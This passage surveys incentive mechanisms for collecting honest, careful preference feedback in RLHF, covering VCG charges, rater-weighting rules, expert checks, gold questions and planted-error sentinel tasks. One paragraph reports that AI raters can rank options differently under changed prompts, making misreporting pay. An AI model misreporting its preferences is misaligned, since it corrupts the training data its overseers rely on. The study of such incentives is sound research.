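The method needs the planner to select the most informative pairs, and its guarantee requires more than d(d + 1)/2 comparisons from each participant, where d is the number of features. With 15 features, that is more than 120 comparisons, over twice as many as Wojtowicz and colleagues had from the average rater. Landolt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electricity market, in which a grid operator pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times, but did not test it on language models.

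### The cost of calculating the charges

To calculate what a group owes, the provider has to know which model it would have trained without that group. This requires one extra training run per group, so a provider with 50 groups would train 51 models to deliver one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

- **Reuse saved models.** Providers usually save copies of a model at several points during training. The provider can look among these copies for the one that suits the other groups best, and treat it as the model they would have had. This takes no extra training, and charges never fall below zero. But the group's own report influenced the saved copies, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be its best choice. Sun and colleagues expect that such a complicated influence would be hard to exploit.
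- **Stop the extra runs early.** The provider trains a model without each group but doesn't finish the job. The group's report has no effect on that model, so honesty remains the best choice. However, the finished model may suit the others better than the half-trained one does, in which case the charge is negative and the provider owes the group money. The provider also still has to pay for the shortened runs.

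Choosing from a fixed list of blended models, as in the experiments, avoids the extra runs. But in a real service, the provider would probably train the specialised models on the groups' own reports. A group could then influence the list by lying, and the theorem would no longer fully apply.

The extra computation comes from training rather than from VCG payments themselves. *Inference Auctions* (2026) applies VCG payments to customers who bid over the order in which a provider processes their requests. The provider can calculate all the charges together, without rerunning the scheduling procedure for each customer.

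### Where the guarantee fails

The charge works because the provider maximises a sum of the groups' values. Some developers would prefer to maximise the value to the worst-off group, as the MaxMin-RLHF method does, or the product of all the groups' values, known as Nash social welfare. Sun and colleagues note that their charge does not apply to either goal.

If the provider wants to do the best it can for the worst-off group, sometimes no charge can prevent misreporting. Suppose group B values model X at 3 and model Y at 4. If group A values them at 10 and 4, the provider should choose Y, which gives the worse-off group 4 instead of 3. If A values them at 3 and 2, the provider should choose X, which gives the worse-off group 3 instead of 2. For a given report from B, A's charge can depend only on which model wins, since A would otherwise choose the cheapest report that leads to the same model.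 If A's values are 10 and 4, it will lie to get X unless X costs at least 6 more than Y. If they are 3 and 2, it will lie to get Y unless X costs at most 1 more than Y. No charge can satisfy both conditions. Sun and colleagues cite a general test for whether some charge can make a training rule strategyproof, which the economist Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987, but they consider it complex to check in practice.

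Even when the goal is a sum, groups can avoid the charge by coordinating their lies. Suppose B in the earlier table of values is split into two halves that each value X at 1.5 and Y at 2.5. If both halves claim that Y is worth 10, Y wins by 22 to 9. Y would still have won with only one of them, so neither half changed the result alone and neither pays anything. Each half gains 1, and A loses 4. A single group could do the same by registering under two names.

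The guarantee also requires that participants value the model in money at the rate the provider assumes. In the two-output example, the lie brought group 1 a gain of 0.185 at a cost of 0.207. If the model were worth 20 per cent more to group 1 than the scaled scores allow it to report, the same lie would bring a gain of 0.222 and be profitable.

AI raters raise a further difficulty because the proof assumes each participant has one fixed set of preferences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that an AI model can rank the same options differently when the prompt changes its role or the framing of the decision. It concludes that, for any payment scheme, some choice of prompts makes honest reporting worse than misreporting. This matters when a model reports under one prompt and its owner judges the result by another. If the prompt and the preferences stay fixed, the usual proof still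 applies.

### Charging individual raters

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply the same idea to the people who label the data. Each rater gives every answer a probability instead of picking one, and a pooling rule combines the ratings. Suppose every rater but one gives two answers probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent, and the last rater believes they should be 60 and 40. One possible rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer, here 20 and 40, and rescales these to add up to 100. Honest ratings produce 33 and 67. If the last rater reports 87 and 13 instead, the pooled result is about 60 and 40, which is what that rater wanted, regardless of how many other raters there are.

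To prevent this, Park and colleagues charge each rater the other raters' total distance from the pooled rating, minus the smallest total distance they could have had without that rater. The developer can calculate this charge from the ratings on each question, without extra training runs. But the method assumes that raters care about the pooled rating on each question, while Sun and colleagues assume that participants care about how the finished model behaves. It also assumes that a rater's dissatisfaction grows with distance from the pooled rating in the way that matches the pooling rule. The paper's experiments cover other methods and don't test these charges.

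### Who could realistically be charged

Hired raters expect to be paid for their work, not charged. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that AI companies could use negative payments. Raters would more easily accept a deduction from their wages. A developer could offer each rater a flat 50 dollars and subtract the charge, as long as the 50 dollars covers the largest possible charge. The flat payment wouldn't change anyone's incentives.

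But this would fail with most hired raters, because the charge gets people to reveal what the finished model is worth to them. Someone who rates answers for a living and will never use the model has no stake in it. That rater does best by scoring every output the same, which has no effect on training and so incurs no charge, and collecting the full 50 dollars. The developer then learns nothing about which answer is better. Getting careful work from such raters requires bonuses for effort.

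Participants who have a stake in the outcome can also free-ride. If three departments all want the same model, each can leave building a reward model to the other two.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* argues that settling small payments with phone users after every query would cost too much. It adds that most payment schemes cover a single round of feedback, while people who give feedback repeatedly can lie now to gain influence later.

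Charging is most realistic when the participants are a few organisations that will use the model and already pay for it. For example, several hospitals might commission a shared assistant, or departments within a firm might share one and有 their own budgets. They can put a price on what they want, and a contract can set out the charges. The provider can also check who they are and how many users they have, which makes it harder to use false names or overstate their size. With so few groups, the extra training runs may also be affordable.

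A model for the general public has none of these advantages. Charging its users would also raise a fairness problem, because a provider that measures value by what people are willing to pay gives more influence to those with more money. In the Pell Grant case, the wealthier majority could outbid the low-income students.

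## Giving more weight to raters whose past answers proved right

When the same people rate outputs repeatedly, a developer can reward honesty with influence instead of money, as Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan propose in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. Each rater has a weight, and the developer trains the model on the weighted average of the reports. Once the right answers become known, inaccurate raters lose more weight than accurate ones. This gives raters a reason to be accurate if they want influence in later rounds or if their pay depends on their weight.

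### Inferring reliability from agreement

An older method estimates reliability without ever learning the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979, and it works in a loop:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate from these guesses how often each rater gives each answer when a given answer is true.
3. Guess the truth again, counting reliable raters more heavily.
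4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to preference labels. A rater's reliability score is their estimated chance of reporting correctly, averaged over the possible true preferences. If the method labels two responses as tied, the developer leaves that pair out of training.

The weakness is that raters can raise their scores by following the majority. Suppose five raters each start with an estimated accuracy of 70 per cent, and four of them choose response A. The estimated probability that the fifth is right is 99 per cent if the fifth also chooses A, but 7 per cent if the fifth chooses B. A rater who spots a mistake that the others missed therefore scores higher by agreeing with them anyway. Hao and Duan also show that if one rater is always right and all the others are always wrong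 in the same way, the loop can get stuck on the wrong answers.

### A weighting rule that makes honesty pay

Checking reports against the truth removes the reward for following the crowd, but a badly designed rule can still reward lying. Hao and Duan give an example in which raters report the probability that response A is right. The truth is 1 if A is right and 0 if it isn't. A report earns a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is off by more than 0.2 but at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

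A rater who believes A has a 0.6 probability of being right, and reports 0.6, will miss by 0.4 if A is right and by 0.6 if A is wrong. The first miss earns a weight of 0.5 and the second earns none, so the expected weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the same rater exaggerates and reports 0.8, the miss is only 0.2 when A is right, which earns a weight of 1. The rater still earns nothing when A is wrong, so the expected weight doubles to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

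Their own rule starts everyone at a weight of 1 and updates it after each round:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The squared error is the square of the gap between report and truth, and the step size α (alpha) sets how fast weights fall. To see why honesty is the best policy, let q be the rater's true belief and r the report. The rater expects a squared error of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

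The report r affects only the (r − q)² term in the expected error, and that term is smallest when r equals q. The new weight falls linearly as the error rises, so the report with the lowest expected error also gives the highest expected weight. A lie now also lowers every later weight, because each weight is a multiple of the previous one.

The other part of the formula, q(1 − q), gives raters a reason to do the work. A rater who reads both responses and becomes 90 per cent sure expects an error of 0.09, while one who skips them and reports 0.5 gets 0.25. At a step size of 0.05, the difference equals 0.8 per cent of the rater's starting weight per round. This will motivate a hired rater only if the weight affects their pay.

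Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had already proved that under this kind of update, raters who want a high weight do best to report what they believe. They also showed that this result depends on squaring the error. If weights fall with the absolute difference between report and truth, a rater who believes the probability is 0.49 does best to report 0.

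### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining forecasts, looks almost the same:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × squared error),

where η (eta) is again a step size. The difference is that the exponential curve flattens out, so each additional bit of error costs less than the one before. Exaggerating makes a rater's error smaller when they are right and larger when they are wrong, and Hedge is too lenient about the larger error. With η = 1, a rater who believes 0.8 can expect to keep 87.4 per cent of their weight by reporting 0.8, and 88.1 per cent by reporting 0.9, even though the expected squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.17. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes the general remedy, which is to use only updates that are linear in the error.

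In practice raters have much less reason to exaggerate, because developers use smaller steps. With five raters and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's recommended step size is about 0.05, and a rater who believes 0.8 then gains most by reporting 0.805. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) cites a proof that under a Hedge-type rule, the largest exaggeration worth making shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

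### How close the average comes to the best rater

The usual measure of success for such rules is regret. Here it means the total squared error of the weighted average over all rounds, minus the total for the single most accurate rater, whom the developer could have identified only in hindsight. For N raters and T rounds, Hao and Duan prove that their rule's regret is at most

3 × √(T ln N / 2).

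Quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles this bound, so the bound on average regret per round halves. In the long run, the weighted average is at least about as accurate as the best rater, even though nobody knew at the start who that was. Going from 10 raters to 100 raises the bound by only about 41 per cent.

The median has no such guarantee. Suppose one rater of three is always right, while the other two always report 0.2 when the truth is 1 and 0.8 when it is 0. The median always equals the two wrong raters' report, so its squared error is 0.64 in every round. Its regret grows linearly, reaching 320 after 500 rounds, compared with at most 50 for the weighting rule. But the comparison favours the weighting rule, because the median is meant for raters who want different things, where no rater is the most accurate.

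The bound also takes a long time to become useful. With five raters and weekly rounds, it falls to 0.05 per round only after about 2,900 weeks, or 56 years. The raters' weights diverged sooner in simulations. With five raters and 20 questions per round, the most accurate rater's share of the total weight rose from 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within 500 rounds. In a version where the developer hears from only one rater per round, that share was still just under 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds.

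Newcomers can catch up, but slowly. At a step size of 0.05, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of an established rater's weight and has an average squared error 0.1 lower overtakes that rater within about 460 rounds. The developer can't simply start newcomers at the full weight of 1, because an inaccurate rater could then recover lost weight by re-registering under a new name.

### Raters who care about their share

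The proof that raters will answer honestly assumes that they want a high weight. But a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that the same update can reward lying when raters care about this share.

Suppose a rater in a large crowd believes 0.5 while everyone else reports 0, and the step size is 0.1. If the truth is 1, everyone else loses 10 per cent of their weight, so each unit of the rater's own weight is a larger share of the total than it would be if the truth were 0. The rater therefore gains more from being accurate when the truth is 1, and the best report is about 0.53.

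Freeman and colleagues correct this by comparing each rater with the group:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − weighted average error)).

Under this rule, raters who care only about their share in the next round do best by reporting honestly, and regret is at most 2√(T ln N). The rule performed almost identically to the uncorrected one on public forecasts of 267 American football games. Raters who plan several rounds ahead may still gain by lying, though the gain was negligible in the paper's examples.

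Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, closed that gap with a rule that picks raters through a series of lotteries. Honesty is a rater's only best strategy, however far ahead the rater plans, provided the rater regards the rounds as independent. But regret grows roughly with √(TN) instead of √(T ln N). With 100 raters, the factor multiplying √T rises from about 2 to 10.

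None of these rules deals with a rater who answers honestly for months to build up a large share of the weight, then lies on the few questions that matter to them. At a step size of 0.05, a round of completely false answers reduces that rater's weight by only 5 per cent.

### A test on radio channels

Hao and Duan tested their rule by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The data covered about 500,000 transmissions on four channels. The reports came from radio measurements with different amounts of noise and bias, not from people. Training ran for 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

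They measured the win rate, which is the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly and the original GPT-2 got wrong. Their rule had the highest win rate of the methods compared, and the median came second. This held for four sizes of GPT-2, and the rule stayed ahead of the median with 5, 15 and 25 raters. The paper gives the win rates only in charts, without stating the figures.

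The measure is flawed because it ignores questions that the original model answered correctly and the fine-tuned one got wrong. If the original is right half the time, a model that answers by flipping a coin has a win rate of 25 per cent without being any better.

The theory also guarantees little for a test this short. For five raters and 20 rounds, the bound on regret is 12, while reporting 0.5 every time would give a total error of only 5. The theory doesn't explain why Hedge did so badly either. Hao and Duan blame dishonest reports, but at the step size they recommend for 20 rounds, a rater whose true belief is 0.8 would gain most by reporting about 0.83. That exaggeration seems too small to ruin the training data, and the paper doesn't specify how raters misreported under Hedge.

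### Where the truth comes out later

The rule works only if the developer eventually learns the right answers. That is realistic for traffic, since California has nearly 40,000 detectors in its road surfaces, and outside companies receive the readings after a delay. It is also realistic for radio, where a receiver can later decode packets that show whether a channel was in use. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowd work has no such check.

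In an earlier paper, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) proposed the same rule for RLHF in general and illustrated it with summaries of Reddit posts. The developer would release the model and treat customers' later preferences as the truth. In their simulation, both the raters' preferences and this "truth" were random numbers.

Customers' preferences are a poor substitute for the truth, because customers can be fooled. If they favour a fluent answer with the wrong tax deadline, weight shifts from raters who know the right date to raters who predict the customers' choice. The weighting would then encourage outputs that seem better than they are.

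The 2026 paper allows for some errors in the check. If the check is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, a rater's best lie differs from the truth by at most 0.05, and average regret rises by at most 0.10 per round. But the proof requires these errors to be independent of what raters report, and they are not when raters and customers like the same misleading features.

Questions of taste or values may have no right answer to check raters against. No later event will reveal how blunt a model should have been, so a developer who picks a reference answer is just giving more weight to raters who share the developer's view. When the right answer does become known, the developer can train on it directly, so raters' reports are useful mainly for questions that must be settled sooner or that nobody will ever check.

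### Trusting, ignoring or inverting each rater

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate reliability without waiting for the truth. They add a trust value for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the probability of preferring response A to response B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−trust × (a − b))),

where a and b are again the two scores. A trust of 1 leaves the formula unchanged. A trust of 0 turns every choice into a coin flip, so that rater's choices carry no information. A rater with a trust of −1 usually picks the worse response, and the developer can learn from the opposite of what they say. The computer learns the trust values and the reward model together, and raters don't need to judge the same pairs.

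The data alone can't show which raters' answers to invert. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so honest raters can't be distinguished from liars with the opposite preferences. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in all raters and all scores at zero, which lets the majority determine the direction. With three reliable raters and one who tended to prefer the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who tended to prefer the worse option, it never found the right direction.

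They then trained simulated robots on comparisons from four simulated raters, one of whom favoured the worse behaviour. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with nearly zero when all raters had equal weight. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two who answered at random and one who favoured the worse behaviour, the method scored about 950 points. A version of Dawid–Skene reached about 850 and later dropped to roughly 700.

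These raters had fixed habits and nothing to gain, so the results don't show what happens when people know how the method works. A saboteur could give reversed answers until their trust turned negative, then switch to honest ones. The method would invert those honest answers until the saboteur's trust became positive again. Raters with unusual but sincere preferences face a worse problem. In the Pell Grant case, low-income students who consistently disagreed with the majority could end up with negative trust, and training would then move the assistant away from what they asked for.

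## Checking raters' work and paying for effort

The methods so far deal mainly with raters who want to influence the finished model. Most hired raters have no such aim, since they label for a living and may never use the model. Liu and colleagues expect people to save effort when nobody checks their work, even without bad intentions. A developer can treat rating like other hired work, inspecting a sample and tying pay to the result.

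In their model, each rater judges a share η (eta) of items with care and flips a coin on the rest. The rater chooses η, and the developer can't see it. The developer can compensate for a low η by collecting more labels, but this is expensive. If careful raters split 60–40 on a pair, raters with η = 0.5 split 55–45, and the developer needs about four times as many labels to tell which response most raters prefer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proved more generally that the information in a label grows with the square of the rater's attention.

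### Expert checks

The usual way to inspect labels is to have an expert, such as a senior rater, judge some of the same pairs. The developer then counts how often the two agree. In Liu and colleagues' model, the probability of agreement is

(1 + cη) / 2.

Here c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way. For a single pair it equals 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2), where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first response and q is the probability that the expert does. The c in the formula is the average of this value over all pairs. It is 1 if careful raters and the expert always choose the same response, and 0 if careful raters are evenly split on every pair. If a careful rater and the expert each have about a 72 per cent chance of choosing the same given response in every pair, c is about 0.2.

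With c = 0.2, the expert agrees with a full-effort rater 60 per cent of the time and with an 80-per-cent-effort rater 58 per cent of the time. To tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of accusing the full-effort rater and a 5 per cent chance of clearing the other, the expert has to check about 6,500 items. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 labels a week as an illustration. At that rate, the expert would have to check everything the rater produces in six and a half weeks.

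Their own estimate is 100 to 500 checks per rater on three public datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback). It is lower because it assumes the best case, in which the checker knows exactly what share of the population prefers each response. A fourth dataset, Skywork, needs far fewer checks because most of its pairs have a clear winner. Even a few hundred checks per rater per week would be impractical. A company that could afford them could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but the experts' work would also need checking.

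### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some items a second time and counting how often they repeat their answer. The probability of self-agreement is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ (delta) describes how unstable a careful rater's judgements are. A rater who gives every item full attention still contradicts themselves with probability δ/2. If δ is 0.1, the careful rater changes their answer 5 per cent of the time.

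| | Expert check (c = 0.2) | Repeated item (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at full effort | 60% | 95% |
| Agreement at 80 per cent effort | 58% | 86% |
| Checks needed for 5 per cent error each way | about 6,500 | about 110 |

Repeated items work better here because a careful rater may have good reasons to disagree with an expert but is unlikely to contradict their own earlier answers. A population can split 72–28 on a question even when each person in it holds a steady opinion. Expert checks are more informative only when c exceeds 1 − δ, which requires pairs with obvious answers and an expert who shares the raters' views. Repeats also need no expert, although the developer pays for about 110 labels that add little to the training data.

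However, the developer has to know δ. A conscientious rater with δ = 0.3 agrees with themselves 85 per cent of the time, about as often as a rater with δ = 0.1 who skips a fifth of the work. Liu and colleagues assumed a range of values for δ in their comparison and did not measure it on people. They also treat δ as unrelated to how close the two responses are. People probably waver more on close pairs, so δ may be highest on datasets such as PKU, where expert checks perform worst and repeats could bring the largest gain.

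The formula also assumes that a rater who skips an item the first time will skip it the second time too. If skipping were independent each time, the 80-per-cent rater's self-agreement would be 79 per cent instead of 86, making the shirking easier to detect.

### Raters who are careless in a consistent way

Raters can save effort in ways other than flipping a coin. A rater who always picks the longer answer agrees with themselves 100 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the careful rater in the table. A rater who pastes every pair into a chatbot will also score well if the chatbot usually picks the same answer both times. Paying for self-agreement would therefore encourage these shortcuts, which do more damage than coin flips.

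Xing argues that people with limited time rely on features that are easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence. If raters split almost evenly between two responses, the responses may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few raters noticed. Xing proved that comparisons alone generally can't separate the quality of the responses from the raters' attention and default habits, even if more of the same labels are collected.

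The developer needs some other source of information. Showing a pair a second time with the responses swapped catches raters who always choose the one on the left, but not those who always choose the longer one. To catch those raters, the developer can include pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be better. Response times may also help. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons that Xing analysed, they provided some information about the size of the difference between two options, which single labels did not.

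### Gold questions

A gold question is a test item with a known answer, mixed into a rater's work to check it. Few preference pairs have such an answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements. The answer must be nearly certain, since otherwise an apparent mistake may just be a difference of opinion. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only on the gold questions.

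They find such questions with a reward model, which estimates the probability that people prefer each response. The developer keeps the pairs for which this probability is closest to 0 or 1, and human experts can then remove unsuitable ones. Among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, the reward model matched the recorded human preference more than 90 per cent of the time on most of the six datasets examined.

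They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Participants received £1, plus a £0.50 bonus if they got both gold questions right. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

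| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed both | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones more clearly. But the gap between good and poor raters was only 4.1 percentage points wider with these questions, or less than a third of one question per person, and there were only 45 people in each group. The other seven items also had fairly clear answers, so the test doesn't show how well gold questions predict care on difficult pairs. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so it also doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder.

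Two gold questions are too few in practice, because a rater who guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, partly because raters can learn to defeat a small set. Gold questions are about as informative as repeats. If careful raters get 95 per cent of them right, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the items gets 86 per cent, so the developer again needs about 110 questions to distinguish that rater from a careful one.

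Questions selected by a reward model's certainty are the pairs that AI models find easiest, so a rater who asks a chatbot will probably pass. If the reward model overvalues length, its most certain pairs may also be ones where it prefers the longer answer, and raters who always choose the longer answer would pass too. Including pairs in which the shorter answer is correct helps with this second problem. These checks still miss raters who skim, answering the obvious pairs properly and guessing on the hard ones, because Liu and colleagues' model assumes that a rater takes equal care over every item.

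### Bonuses and proportional pay

Checks give raters a reason to work only if the result has consequences for them. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. A bonus contract pays a base wage plus a fixed sum for passing, for example by giving consistent answers on at least 90 of 100 repeated items. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks the rater passes.

Either contract costs more than it would if the developer could observe effort directly, because check results depend partly on luck and raters who dislike uncertain income want extra pay to accept it. More informative checks reduce this extra pay. Suppose that judging a batch carefully costs a rater 10 dollars more in effort than flipping coins. Full effort raises self-agreement from 50 to 95 per cent, so pay for full agreement has to be about 22 dollars higher than pay for no agreement to cover the 10 dollars.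 With expert checks and c = 0.2, full effort raises agreement only from 50 to 60 per cent, so the difference in pay has to be 100 dollars. With 100 checks, luck typically moves a careful rater's pay by about 50 cents under repeats and 5 dollars under expert checks.

Liu and colleagues measure a contract's performance by how far the developer's net benefit falls short of what it would be if effort were visible. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

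- 1/n under the best linear contract
- 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract.

They also proved that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n. A developer who uses 100 checks and wants to halve the shortfall needs about 200 checks with linear pay, but about 320 with a bonus.

Bonuses do worse than linear pay because they motivate raters only near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 85 of 100 repeated items, a rater with δ = 0.1 can drop from full effort to 95 per cent effort and still get the bonus 99.8 per cent of the time. Raising the mark to 90 strengthens the incentive, since the same drop lowers the chance of a bonus from 99 to 89 per cent, but a fully careful rater then fails about one batch in a hundred. Adding checks also lets the rater work closer to the pass mark with little extra risk of failing. Under linear pay, each skipped item costs the rater the same amount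 on average, however well they are doing.

Economists had earlier found that bonuses were the best contracts, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially, but they assumed that workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels. An employer then only has to distinguish levels that are clearly different. Liu and colleagues let raters choose any level, including one just below what the developer wants. Liu, Cai and colleagues extended the result for bonuses to other kinds of measurement, such as scores for answers that raters write themselves.

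These rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows and don't show which contract is cheaper with only 20 checks. They also depend on raters disliking risk. For a rater who cares only about average pay, a linear contract works perfectly even with a single check. Liu and colleagues compared the contracts in simulations with assumed costs of effort, and the experiment on Prolific offered only a bonus. A bonus is also easier to explain, which matters because raters have no reason to respond to either contract if they don't understand how effort affects their pay.

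### When the AI is nearly always right

Many labelling tools now show raters an AI's suggested answer, which they can accept or correct. This saves time but changes raters' incentives. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the more reliable the AI becomes, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

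Suppose a thorough check costs the rater 10 cents of effort and catches every error, and the developer pays only for correct labels. Checking changes the rater's pay only when the AI's suggestion is wrong, so the pay per correct label has to be at least 10 cents divided by the AI's error rate for checking to be worthwhile.

| AI error rate | Pay needed per correct label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 dollar |
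| 1% | 10 dollars |
| 0.1% | 100 dollars |

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that this pattern holds for every payment rule that is linear in accuracy. The expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules based on accuracy, including bonuses for high overall scores, can't avoid the problem entirely. For raters who care only about average pay, the minimum payment under any such rule grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. This bound is much weaker, since the logarithm only triples when the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, while 1/p increases a hundredfold.

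The proof covers spot checks and gold questions, because the AI's suggestion is usually right on those items too. It also covers pay based on agreement with other raters. But it assumes payments can't be negative. If a developer could fine raters 100 dollars for each missed error, raters would check carefully and seldom pay the fine, so the wage could stay low. Few people would accept such a contract, especially when an error might be a matter of opinion.

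Experiments give mixed support to the idea that better AI makes people careless. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with help from AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI blindly and performed worse than those with the weaker AI. In a study described in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, radiologists instead gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The contracting model describes people who make an effort only when it pays, but professionals may have other reasons to look carefully.

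### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to show raters a wrong AI suggestion on a small, random share of items and pay a bonus for each one they correct. They call these items sentinel tasks. The rater's reward for checking then depends on how many errors the developer plants, not on how many the AI makes. A rater does best to raise their effort, e, to the point where

ρ × b × q′(e) = k′(e).

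ρ (rho) is the share of items with a planted error, and b is the value of the bonus to the rater. On the left, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error. On the right, k′(e) is the cost of that extra effort. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula.

In the earlier example, a developer who plants errors in 5 per cent of items needs to offer a bonus of 2 dollars. Each item then gives the rater a one-in-twenty chance of the bonus, which averages 10 cents per item and covers the rater's 10 cents of effort. This average is the same whether the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent. The developer also loses some useful work, because it already knows the right answers to the sentinel tasks.

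The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or raters will look only for the planted kind. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct suggestions or reusing past AI mistakes that people have since corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but the developer needs a stock of them. If raters use their own chatbot, the developer can't alter the chatbot's answers but can add items that AI models are known to get wrong. This is the best available way to deal with raters who paste their work into a chatbot, though the developer has to find new items whenever the chatbots improve.

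With only two responses to choose from, a rater could also reject every suggestion. The rater would then earn every sentinel bonus without reading anything, and would spoil nearly all the ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that a rater who doesn't find an error accepts the suggestion. In practice, the developer would also have to include items with correct suggestions and withhold pay from raters who reject them.

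Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations, using data from a post-election survey and a study of proteins. Estimating a quantity to a given precision cost about 80 per cent less than with other methods on the survey data, and about 70 per cent less on the protein data. These savings don't show how real raters would react to planted errors, because the simulated raters responded to pay exactly as Yin and colleagues assumed, and some of the savings may come from the method's rule for choosing which items to label.

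A developer can also avoid paying people to check everything. Knowledge at Wharton reports that organisations may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. People then work on cases where errors are more common, which also makes their effort cheaper to motivate. This policy doesn't help with errors the AI makes confidently, such as a wrong tax deadline in fluent prose.

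### Feedback from unpaid users

Chatbot users also supply preference data. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks them to pick one. Users know better than anyone what they wanted to ask, but they have no contract, no pay to lose and no duty to read both answers. They are also hard to test. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that because users write their own prompts, a platform can't insert gold questions or make people judge the same pair again.

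Their solution is to generate the two answers with different models, one better than the other. If the whole population would prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ (mu), a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Suppose a fully attentive user picks the stronger model with probability μ = 0.74, and each user makes 50 comparisons. Such a user picks it about 37 times, and someone who clicks at random picks it about 25 times, give or take three or four in each case. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across users and estimating each user's attentiveness. The developer then trains only on choices from users who seem attentive.

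From the choices alone, a developer can't tell whether users are attentive and slightly prefer one model, or are inattentive and would strongly prefer it if they read carefully. Users pick the stronger model 60 per cent of the time if μ is 0.6 and everyone is fully attentive, but also if μ is 1 and everyone's attentiveness is 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. An error in this estimate shifts everyone's apparent attentiveness in the same direction, so the developer can still rank users correctly.

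Cai and Li tested the method with 400 simulated users, whose careful judgements came from a reward model. They fine-tuned a language model with DPO, first on everyone's choices and then on those of the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model beat the original, and how often it would have done so if the developer had known each user's true attentiveness.

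| How often the first model's answer is better (μ) | Trained on all users | Trained on users who seemed attentive | Selected by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering had no effect when the two models were equally good, because attentive and careless users then both choose each model equally often. In other tests with unequal models, it raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. Removing too many users made the results worse because too little data remained.

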